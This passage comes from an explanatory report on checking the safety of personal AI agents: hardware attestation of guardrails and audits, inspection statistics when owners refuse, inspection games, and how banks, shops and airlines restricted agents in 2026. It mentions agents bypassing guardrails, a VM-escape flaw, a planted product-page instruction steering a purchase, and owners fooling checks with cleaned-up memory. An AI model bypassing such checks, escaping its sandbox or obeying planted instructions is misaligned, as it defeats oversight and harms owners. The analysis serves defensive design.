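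They also warn that an agent able to run commands inside the environment might bypass the guardrail. One solution they suggest is to let the operator load only text that can't execute. This would severely restrict OpenClaw, because the agent could no longer write and run its own code. The experiment also reached GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard through outside companies, so the proof covers the wrapper's requests to them, but the stranger has to trust that the right model answered.

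### Attesting to a history of actions

An investigator usually wants to know about many actions, and the logs are on a machine the owner controls. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, starts with a signed record in which the agent's software lists each action, who authorised it and what happened. The signature makes later changes to the record detectable, but it doesn't help if someone had already altered the software that writes the record.

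Sokolov's remedy is to put a fingerprint of each outcome, together with a fresh nonce, into a hardware-signed statement that also covers the model. In a small experiment, the verifier accepted an intact record, flagged a machine with a different model measurement, detected a replayed statement and rejected a forged outcome. The experiment used a software imitation of a security chip, an invented record and a stand-in for the model file, so it shows only that the parts work together.

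The proposal has separate verdicts on whether someone authorised the action and whether the machine was in the state its operator claims. An agent on genuine hardware can still make a payment nobody approved. With a rented model, the owner's hardware can't measure the model.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks agents' actions on shared scientific computers as they happen. Each agent gets a list of the folders, network addresses and tools it may use and the amount of data it may send. A monitor on each machine watches the agent's requests to the operating system and sends signed evidence to a central verifier, which can restrict or stop the agent. AEGIS detected all four types of attack the researchers implemented, with a median delay of under a second, and raised no false alarms on the harmless tasks they tried. Checking these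 limits alone caught 75% of attacks, and also checking for known attack patterns raised this to 100%.

AEGIS would be hard to use in a home because it assumes that the defender controls the computers, and at home the owner does. The verifier would also receive a continuous record of which files the agent opened and where it connected, which is far more intrusive than a version check. It is also hard to list everything a personal agent is allowed to do. The Muse that gave its owner's address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace may have used only tools and contacts it was allowed to use.

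### Running a safety test that neither side can rig

Writing about AI that helps score grant applications, Bicakci says, "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." Evidence that an agent behaves safely has to come from tests. Attestation can show that a particular test ran on a particular model and that nobody changed the score.

Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits for a model company and an auditor who don't trust each other. The company doesn't want to reveal its model, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions, because the company could prepare the model for them. The audit has three steps:

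1. If the model is too large for the hardware, the company can shrink it inside a trusted execution environment, which attests that the small version came from the original.
2. The company and the auditor each check the environment's measurement, then send it their material in encrypted form. The environment runs the test and releases only the overall result. The hardware signs the result with fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions, and a public log stores it.
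3. When someone later uses the model, the environment confirms that its fingerprint matches the one in the log and attaches the test result to the answer.

The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors. Handling 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the shielded environment, $2.61 on a similar processor without shielding, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Shielding therefore multiplied the cost by 2.2, and using a processor instead of a graphics chip multiplied it by 21.7, for a combined factor of about 48. The paper's introduction, however, gives 21.7 as the difference between the shielded version and a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times with graphics chips that support attestation.

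Speed would be a bigger obstacle for agents. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip. An inspector needs 1,180 runs to test 20 scenarios for a fault that appears in 5% of runs. At 5,000 tokens a run, those tests would take 37 days on the prototype and about eight hours on the graphics chip.

The design also requires every session to start with an empty memory, so that one user's text can't reach another user. A good score for the model is therefore weak evidence about a personal agent with two years of notes in its memory.

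A more useful version for inspectors would run the test program alongside the owner's agent, on the agent's real memory, inside the same shielded environment. The hardware would prove that the owner hadn't altered the test, and the inspector would see only the score. But the owner could still load a cleaned-up copy of the memory for the test. To prevent this, the harness would have to encrypt the memory with a key that only the approved software can use, and detect when someone restores an old copy. Neither Proof-of-Guardrail nor Attestable Audits does this.

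### Replacing the hardware with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing its private data. The verifier checks the mathematics and doesn't have to trust a chip maker. In principle, a model company could prove that a certain model produced a certain answer while keeping both the model and the prompt secret.

Such proofs still require far too much computation for large models. In April 2026, Bicakci called them computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, and Gloria Z wrote in June that they slow a model down by several orders of magnitude. If the factor were 1,000, a response that normally takes two seconds would take more than half an hour. Proof-of-Guardrail added less than a second to a two-second response, so of the two methods, only trusted execution environments are practical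 for a whole agent.

Smaller claims take much less computation to prove. An owner might use a zero-knowledge proof to show that no payment on a bank-signed statement exceeded $50, without revealing the shops or the exact amounts. Like attestation, this would prove only the stated fact, not how the agent behaves in general.

### When the person under inspection owns the chip

In a company's data centre, the shielding protects the agent's owner from the company that runs the machine, but in the owner's home it has to protect the signing key from the owner. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases a device's owner must not be able to extract the key or change the part that measures the software, because the owner could then forge evidence.

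It is hard for a chip to keep its signing key secret from an owner who has physical access to it and unlimited time. Researchers have published attacks that broke protections of this kind. Someone who extracted one key could sign false statements about any software and sell that service to other owners until a verifier noticed and stopped accepting the key. Attestation from a home computer is therefore more likely to catch careless owners than determined ones.

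Verifiers also have to trust the chip maker. Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem, because outsiders can do so little to audit the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers, so that each party can choose which result to believe. But all of those chips then handle the private data, and a flaw in any one of them can leak it.

Most home computers can't run an agent this way. The AMD and Intel features that shield a whole virtual machine are built for servers. Recent Windows computers generally have a security chip that can attest to how the machine started, but it doesn't shield the agent while it runs. So the hardware that can shield a running agent is least available for the agents that only their owners can open.

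### Muse's confidential virtual machine

Technology that prevents a company from reading its customers' data also prevents it from seeing what their agents do. Meta (2026) announced in September that the confidential version of Muse's virtual machine, encrypted with a key only the owner holds, would follow "later this year". SiliconANGLE reported that each machine would run in a trusted execution environment and that owners would manage their keys locally. As of 5 December 2026, Meta doesn't appear to have released the confidential version.

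Meta already uses this kind of hardware for AI in WhatsApp, where the user's phone is the verifier and Meta's server is the attester. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how the phone compares the server's measurements with a third-party ledger before sending a request. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026) covers a service on the same infrastructure whose chats Meta says it can't read. Those chats disappear by default, whereas Muse has to keep an owner's memory.

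The change could make owners safer. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported flaws that could have let an agent break out of its virtual machine. Encryption would make other owners' data much harder to read after such an escape, though it wouldn't protect Meta's own databases.

Meta has not explained what safety monitoring the confidential version will keep. According to Sheasha, the safety classifiers currently run on the owner's virtual machine but outside the agent's cell. If Meta keeps that design, the classifiers would be inside the encrypted machine and could still work. The right-hand column below is an inference from the two descriptions.

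| Monitoring | Muse today | With a key only the owner holds |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers check what the model receives and writes | Yes | Possible, inside the encrypted machine |
| Sentinel checks outgoing actions | Yes | Possible, inside the encrypted machine |
| Meta's staff read a conversation | Technically possible, but Meta's policy forbids it | Only if the owner shares it |
| Meta searches all owners' records for a new attack | Technically possible | Only through a program on each machine that reports what it finds |
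| The owner reviews the audit trail | Yes | Yes |
| Banks and mail companies keep their own records | Yes | Yes |

The model complicates this because Muse currently sends data out of the virtual machine to run it. Meta could read the prompts where the model runs unless it put the model in shielded hardware too.

Gloria Z argues that preventing misuse may not require anyone to read users' chats. A company could make every request pass through safety filters and use attestation to prove it. A regulator could then confirm that the approved filters were on every Muse machine without asking for any conversations. This would be better evidence than the company's promise. But filters miss some misuse, and staff who can't see those failures will find it harder to correct them.

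Tetali lists appeals and software updates among the difficulties with such systems. If a filter wrongly blocks an owner, they may have to reveal the conversation to contest the decision. A company that can change the software unnoticed could add a way to read the data. To prevent unnoticed changes, the owner's app would have to refuse any version missing from a public list, which regulators could also use to see every version in use.

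### The objection that attestation turns a computer against its owner

Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave the classic version of this objection in *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003). Schoen accepted that attestation helps owners detect when malicious software has changed their computers, but objected that it also lets a company refuse to deal with anyone who uses a competitor's program or has modified their own. Attestation takes away people's freedom to give a false answer when a website asks which browser they are using.

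Schoen proposed an "owner override" that would let someone physically at the computer tell the hardware to sign any description they chose, true or not. Malicious software couldn't do this, so owners could still detect tampering, but a company could no longer use attestation to enforce its preferences against them.

With an owner override, attestation would still help an owner who worries that a malicious skill has altered the harness, but it would be useless to a regulator who suspects the owner. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether anyone besides the owner is entitled to a true answer. The claim is weak for a company that wants to keep customers away from a competitor, and stronger for a stranger whom the agent might deceive. The law already limits what people may do with measuring devices they own, for example by forbidding them to wind back a car's odometer to deceive a buyer.

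Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal of 2023 revived the argument. It would have let websites request a signed statement from the browser about the device and its software, and use it to decide how far to trust the visitor. Google's engineers wanted to help sites detect bots and fraud. Critics, including the browser makers Mozilla and Brave, feared that sites would shut out less common browsers and operating systems. The engineers suggested withholding the statement from a small, random share of visits, so that any site requiring it would turn away some legitimate visitors. Google abandoned the proposal that November in favour of a narrower one for media inside Android apps.

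The exclusion has already happened on phones. Some banking apps don't run on GrapheneOS, a version of Android focused on security and privacy, because they rely on a Google service that checks whether a phone has Google-certified software. GrapheneOS supports hardware attestation, which can prove exactly what the phone is running. Those apps don't accept this proof, although the GrapheneOS developers publish the values an app would need to recognise the system.

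The same could happen to agents. If an owner fixes a flaw in their own copy of OpenClaw, its fingerprint changes, and the copy could fail a check that the flawed official release passes. With several new security advisories a day, a verifier's list of accepted fingerprints could easily lag behind the safest software.

Schoen wanted owners to be able to lie about what is running. A scheme that only lets them decline to attest can still answer part of the objection. But it protects owners only if they lose little by declining, which isn't true for someone who needs the banking app.

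Measuring less of the computer also helps. Schoen was writing about designs that could report on everything a computer had loaded since it started. A trusted execution environment can attest to just one component, such as the code that enforces a spending limit, and leave the owner free to change the rest of the computer. Proof-of-Guardrail works in much the same way, keeping the agent's instructions private and unmeasured.

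The approved list matters as much as the hardware. Birkholz and colleagues allow a verifier to accept a range of values instead of one exact match, so a list could admit any release that contains a given fix, no matter who built it. If the owner made the repair, someone would have to examine the code and add its fingerprint to the list. The scheme would need to offer this review cheaply enough for a volunteer project or a single owner to use.

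## What inspection results show when owners may refuse

A check or an attestation gives a result for one agent, but a regulator usually wants to know what share of all agents is unsafe. That share is easy to estimate if an inspector chooses agents at random and every owner agrees. It is much harder to estimate when owners may refuse, because the agents of those who refuse may differ from the rest.

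### When every owner agrees

The calculation for repeated runs of a behaviour test also works for a random sample of agents. If a share p of all agents would fail the check, the chance that a sample of n agents includes at least one of them is:

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If 2% of agents are unsafe, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The total number of agents hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

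If 300 randomly chosen agents all pass inspection, the regulator can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all agents are unsafe. If 1% or more were unsafe, a random sample of 300 would contain no unsafe agents at most 5% of the time.

Both results assume that the check catches every unsafe agent. In Xiong and Zhang's study, the best scanner caught only about 60% of worrying skills. If the check catches 60% of unsafe agents, the sample of 150 has an 84% chance of producing a failure instead of 95%, and 300 passes show only that the unsafe share is below about 1.7%.

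### What refusals do to the estimate

Now suppose that 60% of owners agree to an inspection and 1% of their agents fail. The share for all agents has two parts:

**unsafe share = (share who agree × unsafe share among them) + (share who refuse × unsafe share among them)**

Unsafe agents whose owners consented to inspection make up 60% of 1%, or 0.6%, of all agents. The inspections do not measure the share made up of unsafe agents whose owners refused, which is 0% if every refuser's agent is safe and 40% if every one is unsafe. The true share of unsafe agents could therefore be anywhere from 0.6% to 40.6%.

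The economist Charles Manski described bounds of this kind in 1989. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply them to election polls. The width of the range always equals the share of people who don't take part, so a larger sample can't narrow it. They propose a "total margin of error" that combines sampling error with the worst possible error from refusals. If a is the share who agree, N is the number of agents inspected, and the regulator reports the midpoint of the range, this margin is:

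**½ × √(a²/N + (1 − a)²)**

Only the first term contains N. If 60% of owners agree, increasing the number of inspections from 300 to 30,000 narrows the margin only from 20.07 to 20.00 percentage points.

Published margins of error usually leave out refusals. Dominitz and Manski give the example of a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. Pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, or about 1.4%, and the poll's stated margin was 2.8 points. An inspection scheme that relied on volunteers could have the same problem. If 5% of owners volunteered and 1% of their agents failed, the unsafe share of all agents could be anywhere from 0.05% to 95.05%.

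The ends of such a range are implausible, since nobody expects every refuser's agent to be unsafe. But a regulator needs evidence to rule out the values in between, and its estimate depends heavily on what it assumes about refusers. The figures below apply when 60% of owners consent.

| Unsafe share among refusers' agents | Unsafe share among all agents |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% |
| 1%, the same as for owners who agree | 1.0% |
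| 5% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 100% | 40.6% |

### How refusers differ in other fields

There seems to be no research on people who refuse an inspection of their agent. The closest evidence comes from health and household surveys, because researchers can sometimes use official records to look up the people who didn't answer.

Mattila, Parkkari and Rimpelä (2007), in *Adolescent survey non-response and later risk of death*, linked surveys of Finns aged 12 to 18 to the national death register. About a fifth of the 78,609 young people had not responded. Over an average of 11 years, their risk of death was twice that of respondents, and their risk of death from intoxication was about three times as high. Non-participants can still differ from participants when the response rate is high. *Alcohol-related Outcomes and All-cause Mortality in the Health 2000 Survey* reports that non-participants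 in another Finnish survey, which very few people had declined, had more alcohol-related harm and higher mortality.

If few people refuse, they can differ a lot from those who accept without changing the overall estimate much. In Brazil, pregnant women could refuse a routine HIV test, but a separate surveillance survey provided results for those who refused. According to *Transitioning from antenatal surveillance surveys to routine HIV testing*, HIV prevalence was 0.59% among women who refused and 0.33% among those who accepted. Only about 15% had refused, so including them raised the estimate from 0.33% to 0.37%.

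However, refusers aren't always worse off or at greater risk than everyone else. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) examines a survey about work that Norway's statistics agency ran after the first COVID-19 lockdown. About 47% of the people invited online completed it, and official records supplied the true figures for everyone. "Active" non-participants, who saw the invitation and declined, and "passive" ones, who never saw it, differed from participants in opposite directions.

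Owners may fail to consent for different reasons. One who declines may have something to hide, or may be a careful person who has locked down the agent and doesn't want a stranger looking at it. One who never answers may have abandoned the agent months ago, leaving it with old software and a working mailbox password. A regulator that counts all of these owners as refusals can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

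A common remedy is to reweight the results so that participants match the population in characteristics such as age and education. This often failed in Norway. Among participants offered the largest rewards, reweighting more than doubled the error in the estimated share of people who had lost their jobs. Reweighting inspection results by the owner's age or country could fail in the same way, because owners of the same age may look after their agents very differently.

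The way an inspector asks for consent also affects who agrees. *National Roadside Survey* (2018), a report by the US federal audit office GAO, describes a voluntary survey of drinking and drug use among drivers. At sites without police, 92% of eligible drivers gave a breath sample and 56% gave blood. Where police directed traffic beside a marked car, the figures were 83% and 36%. The sites may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that more owners could agree to a request from a consumer association than to one from a police force.

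### Facts that narrow the range

A regulator can narrow the range only by learning something about the owners who refused, for example from records kept outside the agent. Suppose the check concerns an outdated version, and scans or provider records show the version for half of the refusers' agents. If 3% of those are outdated, the range narrows from 0.6–40.6% to 1.2–21.2%. For a hosted agent like Muse, the provider could report the version on every machine, so refusals wouldn't matter for this claim.

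Records of harm can help estimate how common a defect is among agents that nobody could inspect. In a 2005 survey in rural South Africa, 59% of 21,305 residents gave no sample for an HIV test. *Adjusting HIV Prevalence for Survey Non-Response Using Mortality Rates* uses later deaths to correct the estimate of HIV prevalence. People with HIV died at a higher rate, so the death rate among untested people helps indicate how many of them were infected.

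Fraud complaints could serve the same purpose for agents. Suppose that each year 20% of the unsafe agents and 1% of the safe agents in the inspected group lead to a complaint, as do 2% of the refusers' agents. If u is the unsafe share among refusers' agents, then 0.20u + 0.01(1 − u) = 0.02, which gives u = 5.3% and an overall unsafe share of 2.7%. The method assumes that each type of agent has the same complaint rate in both groups. If 2% of the refusers' safe agents led to complaints, perhaps because their owners were quicker to complain, the same data would be consistent with no unsafe agents among refusers.

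Random payments provide another kind of evidence. Suppose a regulator offers nothing to half of the owners and $50 to the other half, chosen by lottery:

| Offer | Owners who agree | Failures among them | Possible share for all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 1% | 0.6–40.6% |
| $50 | 80% | 2% | 1.6–21.6% |

The lottery makes the two groups alike, so the true share of unsafe agents must lie in both ranges, which leaves 1.6–21.6%. Unsafe agents whose owners agreed made up 0.6% of the unpaid group and 1.6% of the paid group. If everyone who agrees for nothing would also agree for $50, the payment brought in an extra 20% of owners, and their agents account for the extra 1 percentage point, so 5% of those agents are unsafe. This suggests that agents whose owners still refuse may also be unsafe more often than average.

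Payments work better in some places than in others. In *Nonrepresentativeness in Population Health Research*, Dutz, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) asked 882 randomly chosen Chicago households to post a blood sample for a COVID-19 antibody study. Participation was 6% with no payment, 17% for $100 and 29% for $500. The people who took part for $100 or less lived in neighbourhoods with clearly lower COVID-19 risk than the city as a whole, while the $500 group was close to representative on every neighbourhood measure available.

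In the Norwegian survey, the reward was a small chance of winning a prepaid card, with an expected value of at most about $11. The higher rewards raised participation from 46% to 52% but made the participants less representative. Combining the groups as in the table above narrowed the possible range for the employment rate before the lockdown only slightly, from 30–83% to 34–83%. The true figure was 57%. Payments may therefore have to be large to help much, and a higher agreement rate doesn't prove that the estimate is better.

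An inspector can also return to a random sample of refusers and try harder to get their consent. In the American roadside survey, researchers offered $100 to a few of the drivers who had refused at each site, to find out how much refusals distorted the results. They stopped halfway through, when the survey's methods changed after complaints that taking part looked compulsory. Suppose a regulator followed up a sample of refusers in the running example, and 5% of the agents it inspected failed. If everyone in the sample agreed to inspection, the estimated overall failure rate would be 2.6%, with only ordinary sampling error. If half of them refused again, the overall rate could still be anywhere from 1.6% to 21.6%.

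Many owners who refuse an inspection are likely to refuse a follow-up too. *The HUNT study*, on a large health survey in Norway, reports that 6,918 non-participants answered a short follow-up questionnaire and about 36,000 did not take part at all. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) describes a way to estimate the answers of people who never respond by extending the trend from early to late responders, which works only if that trend continues. In the work survey, reminders and payments changed the mix of participants in opposite directions, so a regulator could reach different conclusions depending on which it used.

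Recording why an owner didn't take part takes almost no effort. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), which applies the idea to HIV testing in Malawi, shows that the range narrows if one reason for not taking part is unrelated to the result. Suppose the 40% of owners without an inspection consist of 30% of all owners who never received the request and 10% who declined. If missing the request has nothing to do with safety, the regulator can leave the 30% out of the calculation, and the range becomes 0.9–15.1%. But a dead email address may well be a sign of a neglected agent, in which case this calculation would be too optimistic.

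Owners could also agree to part of an inspection. Reniers, Araya and colleagues (2009) offered hospital patients in Addis Ababa three levels of consent to study how the choice affects refusal bias (*Implications of the HIV testing protocol for refusal bias in seroprevalence surveys*). An owner who won't open an agent's logs may still allow a version check. If 90% of owners allow that check and 30% open their logs, the range for the share of agents with outdated software is 10 percentage points wide, and the range for the share that have caused harm is 70 points wide. The regulator should publish a separate range for each claim.

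### Owners who decide with the inspection in mind

The calculations so far assume that inspection doesn't affect whether an agent is safe. But some owners choose a risky set-up because it is convenient, and the chance of an inspection may affect their choice. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the theory of such situations, which began with arms control in the 1960s and now also covers auditing and environmental surveillance.

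In a simple version for agents, an owner gains g by running an unsafe agent instead of a safe one, for example because it pays bills without asking. The inspector asks a randomly chosen share q of owners for access. If asked, the owner of an unsafe agent loses F by agreeing, because the inspector finds the fault, or r by refusing, and so chooses the smaller loss, min(F, r). The owner of a safe agent gains and loses nothing.

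Before knowing whether the inspector will ask, the owner can expect an unsafe agent to be worth:

**(1 − q) × g − q × min(F, r)**

This is negative, and the owner is better off with a safe agent, only if:

**q > g / (g + min(F, r))**

With g = 100 and F = 900, everything depends on the cost of refusing.

| Loss from refusing (r) | Best response to a request | Inspection rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
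| 900 | Agree or refuse, at the same cost | Above 10% |
| 100 | Refuse | Above 50% |
| 0 | Refuse | 100%, where the owner only breaks even |

Inspection therefore doesn't deter owners who can refuse it without penalty. They gain whenever the inspector doesn't ask and lose nothing by refusing when the inspector does. A larger penalty for failing doesn't help, because the owner never has to take the check. Raising F from 900 to 9,000 would leave every figure in the table unchanged.

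Here F and r are net losses, after counting any benefit the owner keeps. If an owner can refuse inspection and keep using the unsafe agent, a fine of 100 for refusing only cancels the gain of 100, so r = 0. With a smaller fine, no inspection rate would deter that owner.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same kind of threshold for a state that might break an arms treaty. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) instead assumes that offenders keep their gain even when caught. The threshold is then the gain divided by the penalty, which is 11% instead of 10% in the first row.

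Real inspectors also miss things, so *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) adds a probability that an inspection catches an offender. If an agent inspector finds the fault only half the time, the 10% threshold doubles to 20%. An owner who swaps in a clean copy of the agent before the check lowers the chance of detection further, and might not need to refuse at all.

Announcing the inspection rate can make inspections more effective. Without a commitment, an inspector has a reason to stop checking once everyone complies, and owners then have a reason to stop complying. Avenhaus shows that an inspector who credibly announces a strategy can induce legal behaviour. But *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), which studies a fixed number of inspections over time, finds that this works only as long as inspections remain. If a law allowed one inspection of each agent a year, an owner whose agent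 had just been inspected could loosen its settings until the next year. It would be better to let the lottery pick the same owner twice in a year.

When deterrence works, inspectors find very little. In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that the fines collected by ticket inspectors on public transport covered only about half the inspectors' cost. Avenhaus points out that if inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would pay the fare and there would be no fines. A low failure rate can mean that a scheme is succeeding or that the owners of unsafe agents are refusing inspection, so a regulator needs to publish the refusal rate alongside the failure rate.

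### The example of breath tests

Breath testing of drivers in the United States is a long-running example of inspection that people can refuse. Every state has a law under which a driver suspected of drinking may face a penalty for refusing the test. The average refusal rate across states was 24% in 2011, with a range from 1% to 82%, according to *Breath Test Refusal Rates* by the federal road safety agency, NHTSA.

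*BAC test refusal penalty* (2025) reports that in most states, refusing a blood-alcohol test leads to a licence suspension of 90 to 180 days, which is typically milder than the criminal penalties for failing. In the game's terms, the penalty for refusing (r) is smaller than the penalty for failing (F), so a driver who expects to fail does better by refusing. A study published by the Office of Justice Programs found that refusing had milder consequences than failing in Florida and could help a driver's criminal case in Louisiana. Of eight states where refusals fell significantly, six had strict suspensions with no exception for driving to work. This fits the theory that stricter penalties discourage refusal, though those states may also have changed in other ways.

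States have two ways to close the gap. A model law described by NHTSA punishes refusing a test more heavily than failing it, so that r exceeds F. Some states let police quickly get a warrant for a blood sample, so a driver who refuses the breath test can't avoid giving evidence. For agents, losing access to a service could be another consequence of refusing.

Any penalty r for refusing also applies to owners with safe agents. Suppose such an owner values the privacy lost in an inspection at 200. If r is 100, this owner refuses too, so refusal is poor evidence that an agent is unsafe. If r is 900, the owner agrees, but under pressure. An inspection that reveals less therefore helps deterrence as well as the owner, because a smaller penalty is enough to get owners with safe agents to accept it.

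### Owners who do not know their agent is unsafe

The game assumes that owners know what they are running, but many probably don't. An owner may have missed a security advisory or installed a skill without knowing that it steals passwords. These owners gain nothing from the fault and have no reason to hide it, so a free voluntary check can still work for them.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 unsafe agents belong to owners who don't know about the problem, and that 60% of these owners accept a free check. The owners of the other 20 know and refuse. The check then finds 48 of the 100 unsafe agents, even though there is no penalty for refusing and the scheme deters nobody.

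A penalty for failing could make this result worse. Owners who can't be sure their agents will pass may refuse, and if acceptance fell from 60% to 30%, the check would find only 24 unsafe agents. A voluntary scheme would work better with an offer of repair and a promise not to punish owners for what the inspection finds. It would still need the follow-up methods above to estimate how many unsafe agents remain, because the 20 owners who knew their agents were unsafe all refused.

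## Making access to services depend on a passed check

Owners who knowingly run unsafe agents can refuse a voluntary check without consequence. Under conditional access, an agent may use a service only if it shows proof of a passed check. The owner can still refuse, but the agent then can't use a bank or shop that requires the proof. Insurers, lawmakers and licensing authorities could attach other consequences to refusal.

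| Measure | Who decides | Proof shown | What an owner who refuses loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional access | The website or bank | A recent pass from a checker it accepts | Use of the agent there, though usually not the account |
| Insurance terms | The insurer | A pass, or a signed statement about the agent | A discount, or cover for harm the agent does |
| Shifted liability | A legislature, or a payment network for its members | A pass that was valid when the harm happened | A legal defence, or a limit on what they must pay |
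| Licence for risky abilities | A public authority | A licence that regular checks keep valid | The right to let the agent pay, publish or contact strangers |

### How shops, banks and airlines treated agents in 2026

Amazon asked Meta to remove its site from the Muse assistant entirely, then blocked Muse in September, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). It also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents (TechSpot, 2026, *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*). Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, let Muse in. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, points to a commercial motive: retailers like Amazon want human visitors, whose attention they can sell to advertisers and who may buy something extra. Walmart announced a partnership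 in October 2025 that would let people buy its products inside ChatGPT.

JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on 13 October that the bank would not give just any outside agent access. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bank blocks agents that log in with a customer's password but supports data sharing through open banking providers, which pass on account data with the customer's permission. Muse already reads balances and transactions through one such provider, Plaid, so the block doesn't necessarily stop a Muse from seeing its owner's account data. Other large American banks are also restricting agents, according to *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026).

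On 11 November, United (2026) announced restrictions on AI agents that use its website and app or book through travel agencies. The airline warned of exposed passwords, unintended purchases and lost air miles. It also said that a human has to confirm at check-in that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives. United's statement covers only "unauthorized" agents and does not explain how an agent could become authorised, though CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) calls the restrictions a ban. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, objects that the wording is broad enough to cover tools that only search for flights payable in miles.

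None of these companies appears to offer owners a check that their agent could pass to gain access. They block OpenClaw however carefully its owner has configured it, so the blocks give owners no reason to make their agents safer. The German broker Scalable Capital came closer to a graded rule in August. Hong reports that its customers can have ChatGPT, Claude or Grok analyse their portfolios and place trades, but must approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money.

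### What the Ninth Circuit decided

A company that refuses agents still has to keep them out. Masnick and Moody recount on the website Techdirt that Amazon told the AI company Perplexity its shopping agent was not welcome, but Perplexity got around the block by leaving out the name that would have identified the software. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. A district court ordered Perplexity to stay out of Amazon customers' accounts in March 2026, but the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August.

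The decision depended on who "accessed" Amazon's computers. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the agent, called the Assistant, takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the customer accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool, and that Amazon was therefore unlikely to win. It also found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing.

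This reasoning fits an OpenClaw agent on a home computer better than it fits Muse. Muse browses from Meta's cloud, and the court left open whether a company might itself be accessing a website if its servers contact the site directly or its agent has more autonomy.

The ruling doesn't give agents a right of entry. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the opinion is narrow and concerns only a temporary order and two anti-hacking laws. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote confirming that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. He also raises the possibility that Amazon might make claims against customers instead, if they are the ones accessing the site. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Perplexity out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals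 Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

A website can set conditions for agents in its terms and close the accounts of customers who break them, but anti-hacking law may not help the site against the maker of an agent that conceals that it is an agent. Owners have a reason to be open about using an agent if the site admits agents on reasonable conditions, but to disguise it if the site blocks every agent that identifies itself.

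### Identifying an agent does not show that it is safe

Signatures can replace the names that any visiting software can copy. In Web Bot Auth, a scheme that the Internet Engineering Task Force took up in 2025, an agent proves who runs it in three steps:

1. The operator creates a private key for signing and publishes the matching public key at its own web address.
2. The agent signs each request. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time, so nobody can reuse it elsewhere or much later.
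3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.

Someone who runs OpenClaw at home could publish a key too, but a shop would have no particular reason to trust it. Payment networks deal with this by keeping lists of approved agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on the same kind of signature. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives registered agents a token that stands in for the card number. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the owner digitally signs "mandates", which are statements of what the owner has authorised. Meta and the customer-service company Sierra are developing Poppy, a protocol for agents that deal with companies on a customer's behalf.

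| Scheme | What the other side can verify | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Who signed the request | Whether anyone has tested the agent |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | That Visa approved the agent, and whether it came to browse or to pay | How this owner's skills and memory affect it |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | That a registered agent is paying with the cardholder's permission | Whether hidden text steered the purchase |
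| AP2 | That the owner authorised this purchase or these limits | Whether the agent chose well within the limits |
| Poppy | Which agent is acting, and that the customer agreed | Whether it will keep to the task |

Suppose an owner signs a mandate for a blue jumper costing up to $50, and the agent reads a planted instruction on a product page and buys a bad jumper for $49. The signature, mandate and payment are all valid. All these schemes prove identity or permission, but not safety. One reason, according to Otsuka and colleagues, is that the same model can respond differently to the same input.

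Approval by a payment network comes closest to a safety check, since the network can examine a company before admitting it and expel it after too much fraud. But the approval covers the company's service, not the notes one owner's agent has written to itself. A site that wanted evidence of safety would also have to ask for something like a signed result from a recent check, and use the identity scheme to confirm that the result belongs to the agent presenting it.

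### Insurance, liability and licences

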